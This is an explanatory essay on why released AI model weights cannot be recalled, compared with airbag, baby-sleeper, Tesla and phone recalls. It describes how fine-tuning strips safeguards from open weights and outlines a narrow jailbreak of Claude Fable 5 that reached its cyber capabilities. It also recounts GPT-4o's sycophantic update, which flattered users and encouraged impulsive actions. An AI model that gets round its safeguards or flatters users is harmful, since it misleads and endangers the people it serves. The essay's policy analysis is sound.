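# Why released AI model weights and the capabilities that spread from them cannot be recalled

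## What a recall is and what it assumes

A product recall is a campaign to get a dangerous product back from the people who own it, or to repair it, replace it or stop them using it. The maker usually runs the campaign and pays for it, sometimes because a regulator has ordered it to. Recalls cover cars, cots, toasters and phone batteries. If designers and testers miss a hazard, someone can still retrieve the product after it has been sold.

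Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, as files that anyone may download. A model can turn out to be dangerous after release, and people who work on AI policy disagree about what follows if it cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." This is probably true of the files. But "recall" is a term from product law whose meaning is less obvious than it looks, and the broader claim that a release is irreversible combines several claims that need different evidence.

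### Recall, withdrawal, repair and warning

EU law distinguishes recalls from withdrawals mainly by where the product is. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's general safety law for consumer products, defines a recall as "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have. A withdrawal keeps a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching them. Taking an unsafe lamp off a shop's shelves is a withdrawal, and it does nothing about the lamps already in people's homes. A safety warning is weaker than a recall because owners keep the product and are only told how to use it safely.

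Repair is one of the remedies in a recall. The company responsible must normally offer the consumer a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund, and it pays for shipping. If the repair is easy and safe, the company may let consumers do it themselves by sending them free parts or a software update. The "return" in the definition therefore isn't always literal, since someone can take part in a recall by installing a safety update on a device they keep.

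American law uses the word even more loosely. Under section 2064 of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, can order a company to stop distributing a product, publish a notice and write to every buyer it knows of. It can also order repair, replacement or refund. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines a "recall" as any one or more of the actions that such an order requires, so a public notice alone can count. CPSC staff explain in *How to Conduct a Recall* that they use the word broadly because the public and the media respond to "recall" more readily than to "corrective action". Cars fall under a separate statute, in title 49, which also requires the maker to notify owners and then repair, replace or refund.

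*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines both withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal means much the same as it does for physical products such as lamps. Recall covers return to the provider but also "taking out of service or disabling the use of an AI system", which is sensible because software can't be physically sent back. The recall definition applies only to systems that "deployers" have received. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a hobbyist with a model on a home computer falls outside the definition. The definition also covers AI *systems* rather than general-purpose AI *models*, which the Act defines separately as things that others can build into systems. Article 93 contains a separate power to seek the recall of models.

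A recall usually means a measure to get a product already in users' hands returned, repaired, disabled or taken out of use. A withdrawal usually means a measure to stop further supply, and a warning alone is neither. A developer that deletes a model from its download page has withdrawn it, but whether it has also recalled the model depends on what happens to the copies people already have.

### Five assumptions

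No legislature wrote down the conditions under which recalls work, but one can read them off the tools that regulators use.

1. The units are finite and do not multiply. A US recall notice normally gives the number of units affected. EU manufacturers must report, where they know it, how many are still circulating in each member state. The CPSC's *Recall Checklist* has companies stop production, identify the date codes and model numbers, and put a permanent mark on reworked units so that nobody confuses them with defective ones. All this makes sense only if the stock of dangerous units can do nothing but shrink once the factory stops.

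2. Somebody can find the holders. Businesses in the EU must be able to say, for six years, who supplied them with a product and which businesses they supplied in turn. They must directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, and use whatever customer data they hold to do so. Cars are the favourable case, because their owners register them. For the buyer who paid cash for a kettle there remain shop notices, social media and the press.

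3. The maker or a regulator can repair, disable or retrieve the unit. A working remedy has to exist, and it has to reach the object. The CPSC approves the company's plan in advance and can amend it if the remedy turns out not to work.

4. Holders have a reason to cooperate. The remedy is free, and the owner of a faulty heater is usually the person it would burn. EU rules even ban words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" from recall notices, because they make the risk sound smaller. How far the motive carries people in practice is what completion rates measure, meaning the share of recalled units that somebody in fact repaired, returned or destroyed.

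5. Harm done before the remedy stays within bounds, and money can make up for it. A recall deals with the injuries that have not happened yet. For those that have, the European Union regulation leaves liability to national law, whatever recall an authority has ordered. That presupposes a defendant who can pay and a loss that a court can price.

Some of these conditions are stricter than others. Recalls can work with incomplete records and owners who don't bother to respond. The CPSC's *Recall Handbook* aims to retrieve as many hazardous products as possible, so it would be unfair to demand that a recall of AI models retrieve every copy. But even a partial recall depends on units not multiplying, because otherwise the units it misses can be used to replace the ones it removes. If a recall finds 900 of 1,000 defective heaters, the danger is permanently reduced to the other 100. If 900 of 1,000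 copies of a file are deleted, anyone who holds one of the remaining 100 can make another 900 in an afternoon.

The motive to cooperate with a recall also depends on who could get hurt. A faulty heater mostly endangers the holder's own household, which gives the holder a reason to return it. Someone who keeps a tool because it can harm other people doesn't have that reason, and a recall notice mainly confirms to them that the tool works.

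### Weights, and what a download copies

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine the output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, explains in its 2024 report on open models that developers arrive at these numbers through training, in which they run the model on many examples and the weights are adjusted to serve the objective the developers have set. The weights are the expensive part of a working product, though not the only part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues.

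A hosted model stays on servers that its provider or a contractor controls. With Anthropic's Claude 4, for example, the user sends text to the server and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has weights that anyone may download. Many people call these models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers keep the training data and code private. Some developers attach licences that restrict use, though NTIA notes that these can be hard to enforce.

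Whoever has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that alters an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A university might fine-tune a general model on text in a minority language that the developer had neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures that make the model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. A derivative is any model made from another model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, by merging two models or by compression, such as rounding every number to lower precision so that the model fits on a laptop.

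Under the EU regulation, a business that substantially changes a product in a way that affects its safety takes on the manufacturer's duties for what it changed. Consumers who alter a product for their own use do not. The rule works if whoever altered the product can be identified and found.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. For example, a company could put a million questions to a competitor's hosted model, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The company's model would then have some of the abilities of the competitor's model, even though the competitor never released its weights.

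Downloading a model copies a long list of numbers, called weights. Ten billion weights at two bytes each make a 20-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the file to 5 gigabytes. The recipient gets an identical copy, and the original stays on the server. Changing or deleting one file then has no effect on the other. To run the model, the user loads the weights into separate software that does the arithmetic, on a home machine or a rented one. That software needs nothing from the publisher and can run offline.

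The publisher may well have a log showing which account or network address downloaded the file, but copies that the recipient makes for others appear in nobody's records. Shipping protective software with the weights, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, does little to help. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, regard such external tools as valuable but trivial for the user to switch off. A remote kill switch in the accompanying software would have the same weakness, since the user can run the weights with other software. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can monitor requests and can replace the model behind the same web page with an earlier version, called a rollback, without asking users.

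### The claim that release is irreversible

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of released weights, and that a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone install it. NTIA similarly wrote in 2024 that developers who release weights "cannot rescind access to the weights", and that it is difficult to "un-release" them once they have spread. The agency's example is Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party can shut the exchange down. Casper and colleagues likewise see no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing the copies they have.

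This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the sources overlap. Casper was in the writing group for the international report and co-wrote the other paper with Bengio, and that paper also cites NTIA. Still, the argument rests on how files work, which anyone can check.

The same sources claim only that nobody can reach *every* copy of a released model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests can target them. Reducing how many people use a model is a more modest goal than recalling every copy, and evidence that a full recall is impossible does not count against it.

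"Irreversible" also covers three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The narrowest is that nobody can retrieve the copies. It concerns files and the people who hold them, and it contradicts most of the assumptions behind a recall, because the copies multiply, no repair reaches them, their holders are unknown, and the holders who matter most do not want a repair.

A stronger claim is that a capability cannot be recalled even if the model that has it can. If every copy of a model vanished, models distilled from it would still run, and rival developers would still know that the capability is possible and have some idea of how to reproduce it. Bengio and colleagues estimated that, as of early 2026, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, many abilities now available only through a provider's servers will be downloadable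 in about a year, even without a leak. Toaster recalls don't face this problem, because nobody else is trying to reproduce the defect after the defective toasters are scrapped.

Some harms cannot be repaired, but that has little to do with open weights in particular. A car recall does not bring back a driver who died before the letter arrived, and a hosted model could contribute to a death before it is rolled back. Open weights may differ in how long the harm can continue afterwards.

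The fact that released weights cannot be recalled does not show that developers should withhold them. An old, weak model is as hard to recall as a dangerous one, but nobody needs to recall it. NTIA therefore considers marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The agency does not treat the existence of one unsafe system as an excuse for publishing another, and Bengio and colleagues warn that many small added risks can sum to a large one. Irreversibility does create a timing problem for policy. NTIA observes that most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release, when a restriction can achieve the least.

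## Takata airbags: what a physical recall achieves

The Takata airbag recall, the largest car recall in history, had most of the advantages a recall can have. The defective cars can't be copied, their owners register them, dealers replace the part for free, and few drivers want to keep an airbag that might explode. Even so, the recall is unfinished. In *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, counted about 67 million defective inflators under recall. Carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of them, or 75%, leaving about 17 million.

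### Finding and repairing the cars

An inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the airbag with gas. The Japanese company Takata used a form of ammonium nitrate as the propellant, according to the news site BTW Media (2026). NHTSA explains in its *Takata Recall Spotlight* that long exposure to heat and humidity can make these inflators explode when the airbag deploys and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Because the damage builds up over years, an inflator that was safe when the car was new can be deadly a decade later, when a second or third owner may be driving it.

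To reach that owner, a carmaker matches the car's identification number to a name and address in state registration records, then writes and calls. Fortune (2016) reported that by April 2016 Honda alone had sent more than 9.9 million mailers, 11.9 million postcards and 4.5 million emails, and had made 12.8 million phone calls. Many addresses were probably out of date. NHTSA reported in 2018 that when one manufacturer obtained fresh registration data, it found that 30% of its owner information had changed in the past year. Two others found that when an address had changed, the car had a new owner 73% of the time.

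A mechanic also has to fit each new inflator by hand, whereas a maker can send a software fix over a network. For years there were too few inflators. Honda had brought in three more suppliers by May 2015, according to Automotive Fleet's *Injury Allegations Tied to Defective Air Bags Climb* (2015). NHTSA sorted the cars into twelve priority groups and warned owners that parts would become available for different vehicles on different dates. Carmakers gave priority to humid regions such as Florida and the Gulf Coast, where the inflators were most likely to fail. When the recall covered 23.4 million airbags, carmakers had replaced 29.5% in those regions and 22.5% overall, according to *Takata Recall Update* on the website Cars.com. This was a sensible way to ration parts, but some drivers learned of the danger before replacements were available for their cars.

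By November 2014, carmakers had repaired only about 6% of the almost 8 million cars they had recalled in the previous two years (Insurance Journal, *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired*, 2014). NHTSA later gave carmakers ten quarters to repair every car, although the average completion rate after that long was only about 30% (Cars.com, *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs*). Twelve carmakers then missed a December 2017 deadline, having repaired 65% of the 20 million vehicles in the highest-priority groups (FenderBender, *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline*, 2018). That was still roughly double the usual rate, and the completion rate kept rising as the recall grew.

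NHTSA's count of 17 million outstanding inflators is more than five years old. The current number is probably well below that, since carmakers have kept repairing cars and owners have kept scrapping them.

### Deaths after the recall

NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the US since 2009. In July 2026, BTW Media found the same total on the agency's website, along with at least 400 alleged injuries. The confirmed toll was 11 in October 2016, according to Fortune, and 18 in January 2021. Confirmation can take years, so these dates are only a rough guide to when people died. The 28th death, covered in Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024), happened in Alabama in 2018.

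Some of these people died in cars that had been under recall for a long time. Honda recalled a 2002 Accord in 2011 and made more than 300 attempts to reach its owner, but nobody completed the repair before a fatal crash in Kentucky, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The owner had bought the car in 2008, so a change of owner after the recall can't explain the failure. In a similar case, Ford sent more than a hundred notices to an owner's home before a death, followed by text messages and a visit from a canvasser, Claims Journal (2022) reported. Ford put its completion rate at 97%, which is unusually high for a recall. Chrysler's parent company, Stellantis, resorted to urging the owners of 276,000 older vehicles to stop driving them immediately.

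Registration records also help only with parts the carmaker knows about. NHTSA is investigating a separate set of replacement inflators, probably imported illegally. It knows of twelve that ruptured, at least ten of which had been installed after an earlier crash. Despite "substantial efforts", the agency cannot confidently estimate how many are in the country. The cars are registered, like those with Takata inflators, but no record shows which of them contain these parts.

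### Goods whose buyers nobody knows

Makers of household goods rarely know who bought them, and their recalls do much worse. At the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), staff presented an analysis of 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Companies had corrected about 65% of all units, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The rate was far higher for unsold units, and manufacturers corrected around 90% of the ones they still held in 2016.

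The 65% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether recalls work, because it also counts withdrawals, such as a manufacturer clearing its own warehouse. Even the 6% may be biased upward. Kids In Danger (2017), a product safety advocacy group, pointed out that recalls with poor return rates tend to stay open longest, so an analysis of closed cases leaves many of them out.

A newer, higher figure rests on thin data. For *Recall Reality* (2024), Kids In Danger requested company progress reports on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022. Only 34 of the reports were complete enough to use, and they showed that companies had corrected an average of 22% of the units that consumers held. For another 23 recalls, which were much larger on average, companies had used a provision of federal law to keep the data from the public. One of these covered 2.2 million baby rockers, while a recall of 84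 toy mirrors came with 17 months of reports. The average appears to count each recall equally, whatever its size, so the two studies do not show that completion rose from 6% to 22%.

The low response to Fisher-Price's recall of the Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper, probably led to more deaths. The company recalled all 4.7 million sleepers on April 12, 2019, after infants had died in them, some after rolling from their backs onto their sides or stomachs while unrestrained. That announcement mentioned over 30 deaths. In January 2023 the company and the CPSC announced the recall again, in *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). Axios' *Baby sleeper recalls reissued after more infants died* (2023) reported that the authorities had since learned of 70 more deaths, at least eight of which happened after the recall. As many as 62 of the 70 may therefore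 have happened before it, in which case the first announcement included only about a third of the deaths up to that point.

Withdrawing the Rock 'n Play sleepers from sale worked much better than recalling them. Hoehn-Saric (2023) wrote in the CPSC's *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric* that babies kept dying in the sleepers even though they were off the market and illegal to sell. The remedy was also weak. According to Kids In Danger (2023), Fisher-Price offered cash only for sleepers bought new on or after October 12, 2018, six months before the recall, and other owners could get a voucher. The group also suspected that many caregivers who had heard of the recall did not take the danger seriously. This is plausible, because a parent whose first child slept safely in a Rock 'n Play has some evidence, though misleading, that it is safe for the second.

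### What raises or lowers completion

Direct notice seems to help most. CPSC staff found that consumers' completion rate was about 50% when companies contacted all or nearly all buyers individually, compared with 6% when companies relied on a press release. Part of this gap may come from the products. Only a company that knows who its buyers are can contact them individually, and such companies may sell more expensive goods, or sell them online.

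The Takata recall offers somewhat better evidence. In 18 states, owners received letters with the logo of the state department of motor vehicles, and NHTSA reported that the number of new repairs rose by 219% on average afterwards. That is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have contributed. But carmakers also sent letters with the logo of the Californian city of La Puente, and new repairs there were 166–202% higher than in the rest of the state. These owners had presumably heard from their carmaker already, so the sender seems to matter as well as the message, perhaps because a letter from the government looks less like advertising.

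Consumers are also more likely to respond to a recall when the product is expensive. They had about 4% of products priced under $20 corrected, and about 32% of those priced at $10,000 or more. The rate for products priced between $1,000 and $4,999 was only 15%, but it would have been about 33% without a single recall of about 1.6 million units. CPSC staff also found that people responded more when a company let them choose between remedies. A full refund should help for the same reason that a high price does, though the staff did not measure the effect of refund size separately.

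Older cars have much lower repair rates than newer ones, according to NHTSA. This is probably partly because cars change owners and the records become outdated. Owners may also be less willing to give up a morning to repair an old car, since it is worth less to them. The low repair rate for older cars was especially bad for the Takata recall, because the oldest inflators had spent the longest in the heat.

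Evidence that people respond more to recalls of more dangerous products is mixed. The CPSC's staff found lower completion rates for products they had classed as higher-risk, though I doubt that greater danger makes people less likely to respond.

The comparison group consisted of low-hazard cases in Fast Track, the agency's programme for faster recalls, and companies that use the programme may simply be better organised. Two recalls of emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help, had very high completion rates. Staff credited the seriousness of the risk, but the companies also had their customers' contact details, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

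Many companies could probably improve their recalls with little effort. Williams (2018) noted in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* that very few firms seemed to develop a marketing strategy for their recalls, although they presumably had one for selling the product.

### What a completion rate leaves out

A recall can be fairly successful despite a low completion rate. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears about the recall may throw the toy away instead of returning it, which removes the hazard, but the CPSC still counts the toy as uncorrected. Units that owners scrapped before the recall began also count as uncorrected.

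There are also errors in the other direction. The CPSC knows how many people requested a repair kit, but not how many installed it. It also relies on monthly reports from companies, and GAO found that only 61% of firms had submitted more than three-quarters of the reports they owed.

Completion rates also measure inflators replaced rather than injuries prevented. Replacing an old inflator in Florida prevents more harm on average than replacing a newer one in a cool, dry state, but each adds the same amount to the rate. Nobody can observe how many of the 50 million Takata inflators would have exploded if carmakers had left them in place.

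Finally, a completion rate leaves out what happens to the units that nobody repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company recalls 100 defective heaters and repairs 70 of them immediately. Owners scrap 20% of the remaining heaters each year:

| Years after the recall | Unrepaired heaters still in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 24 |
| 5 | about 10 |
| 10 | about 3 |
| 16 | fewer than 1 |

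The completion rate stays at 70% throughout, but the danger almost disappears. If one heater in use for one year counts as one heater-year of danger, the 30 unrepaired heaters add up to 150 heater-years (30 divided by 0.2), compared with 500 without a recall.

If the parts arrive three years late, owners will already have scrapped 49 of the 100 heaters. If the company then repairs 70% of the remaining 51, or about 36 heaters, the completion rate is 36%, even though only 15 dangerous heaters are left. But the total danger is about 321 heater-years, more than twice as much as with a prompt repair, and most of it occurs before the parts arrive.

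The example assumes that each heater stays equally dangerous, but Takata inflators become more dangerous with age. If the yearly risk from each surviving heater grew by more than 25% a year, the total danger would rise for a while even as owners scrapped 20% of the heaters each year. It would eventually fall, because a heater's risk cannot exceed 100% and the number of heaters keeps shrinking. All unrepaired Takata inflators will likewise end up in scrapyards eventually, even if their owners ignore the recall letters, whereas a copied file does not wear out.

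## Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and Tesla: withdrawal and repair at a distance

The provider of a hosted AI model can withdraw it from every user in a single evening. Users never hold a copy, so withdrawal achieves most of what a recall would. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

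Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the release, the company had thought a model of this kind so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

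On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

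At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even one living in the US or working for Anthropic. The order did not bar Americans, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for all users and left its other models running.

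The cut-off of Fable 5 took less than five hours. Willison (2026) timed it with a script that sent the model a one-word message about once a minute, as described in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement. The script got a reply at 9:57 p.m. and, at 9:59, an error that suggested using the older Claude Opus 4.8. Honda, by contrast, had sent millions of letters about its airbags and still could not get some owners to go to a dealer.

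A hosted model meets most of the assumptions behind a recall. When the developer cuts off access, every user loses the model, including anyone who wants it for an attack. Cutting off access does not remedy harm already done.

Resellers complicate this slightly, because customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any of their vendors might keep routing requests to a suspended model. Still, a handful of large cloud companies are much easier to contact than millions of car owners.

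### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote in a post on X giving the administration's account that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. According to Sacks, officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious. He also said that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible (Fortune, 2026).

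Lutnick's letter described a more specific danger. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak,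 and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic's later account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration.

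On the technical question, Anthropic's case looks stronger, mostly because it is more specific. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a launch to defend, but anyone with the report could repeat them. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though it is unclear how many had read the report.

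The government disclosed less of its reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses models. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes an emergency seem less likely, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

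Whether Amodei refused to fix anything is harder to settle. One official blamed the company's "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused a fix, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the dispute. The speed of the shutdown is not evidence that it was justified, since a provider can disable a safe model as quickly as a dangerous one.

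### A staged return

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about two and a half weeks after the shutdown.

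Anthropic had meanwhile repaired it by training a new classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model produces. If it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Users cannot switch the classifier off, because it does not run on their computers.

The repair made the product somewhat worse. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

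### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 involved much less conflict, because the company wanted the update gone. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

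The fault came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

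OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well, as would be expected if the fault was that the model pleased people too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The company watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it made a quick patch to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, which left the model itself unchanged. On Monday OpenAI started replacing the updated model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back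 first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

Some people therefore used the faulty version for up to about five days, though the patch made its faults milder towards the end. The rollback took longer than Anthropic's shutdown, probably because replacing a model without interrupting the service is harder than switching one off. OpenAI says it took the time to keep the system stable and avoid new problems.

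A rollback also requires an earlier version good enough to return to. OpenAI had one that people had been using until that week, so users lost little beyond any other improvements in the update. Anthropic couldn't have done the same, because Fable 5 was new and the most similar model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards.

### Cars and phones that update themselves

Connected products fall between a hosted model and an airbag because the owner keeps the object, but the maker can change its software over a network. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had made with any version of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA had spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes in which drivers were using it. The agency found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC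 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update that made visual alerts more prominent and added checks on whether drivers were paying attention, though the details depended on the car's hardware. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, according to a passage from the recall filing that appeared in Teslarati.

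NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled Teslas as remedied at the end of 2025, a completion rate of 98.8%, up from 98.1% a year earlier. The Takata recall had reached 75% by 2021, with far more effort per car. But replacing a Takata inflator removes the part that explodes, whereas Tesla's rate counts cars that have the new software, which helps only if it changes how people drive.

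NHTSA soon doubted that the update had fixed the problem, and in April 2024 it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. It knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. In tests with the cabin camera obscured, the agency could not find a difference in when driver warnings began between cars with and without the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Part of the remedy also worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could reverse it. Auto Dealer Today reported that Tesla had released other updates outside the recall that "appear related" to the agency's concerns, and that NHTSA wanted to know why the recall had not included them.

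The 20 crashes are weak evidence by themselves, because among two million cars some would crash even after a good repair, and nobody knows how many crashes the update prevented. The camera test is more worrying because it compares the two versions directly, but it covers only one condition. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome, so it is unclear whether a recall that reached nearly 99% of cars made them much safer.

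An over-the-air repair can satisfy the regulator. In April 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reported that Tesla had sent out several updates to help the cars detect obstacles and blocked cameras. The problem was also much milder. It mostly involved low-speed bumps into gates and parked cars, with no reported injuries. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

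Samsung used a software update to disable a product instead of repairing it. In the autumn of 2016, the company recalled the Galaxy Note 7 phone because its battery could catch fire. By December, owners had returned more than 93% of the phones sold in the US, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. The update reached many of the owners who had not accepted a refund, as long as their phones were still connected. The carrier Verizon at first declined to send it out, because customers without another phone might be unable to call for help over the holidays.

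It is easier to tell whether disabling a product has worked than whether repairing it has. A phone that cannot charge soon becomes unusable even if its owner objects to the recall, whereas a driver can ignore a more prominent warning. Likewise, nobody could misuse Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers while it was off. Now that it is back, Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, and the company thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

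### What a shutdown depends on, and what it leaves behind

Someone has to notice a fault before the provider can remove it. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in the answers they read, and many complained. A person who uses a model to write malicious code has no reason to complain, so the provider has to look for the misuse itself. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason, and admits that the policy has lost it some of their goodwill. Even so, the report that led to the shutdown came from Amazon.

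The provider also has to agree that the fault is serious, or someone has to compel it to act. Anthropic would almost certainly have left Fable 5 running on June 12 without the government's order. The legal basis for that order is uncertain. For years the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that such a bill would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If a court agreed that the department had exceeded its authority, a reluctant provider would have less reason to switch off its servers, even though it could do so just as easily.

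A shutdown also takes a service away from people who were using it well. The owner of a recalled car can usually keep driving it until the repair, even if that is unwise, but Fable 5's users could not keep using the model. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that had built the model into their software or customer dealings might face interruptions, even if all their staff were American. The partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in important systems lost access to it for two weeks. If attackers had comparable tools during that time, the shutdown may have made some of those systems less safe. Opus 4.8 was available as a weaker substitute.

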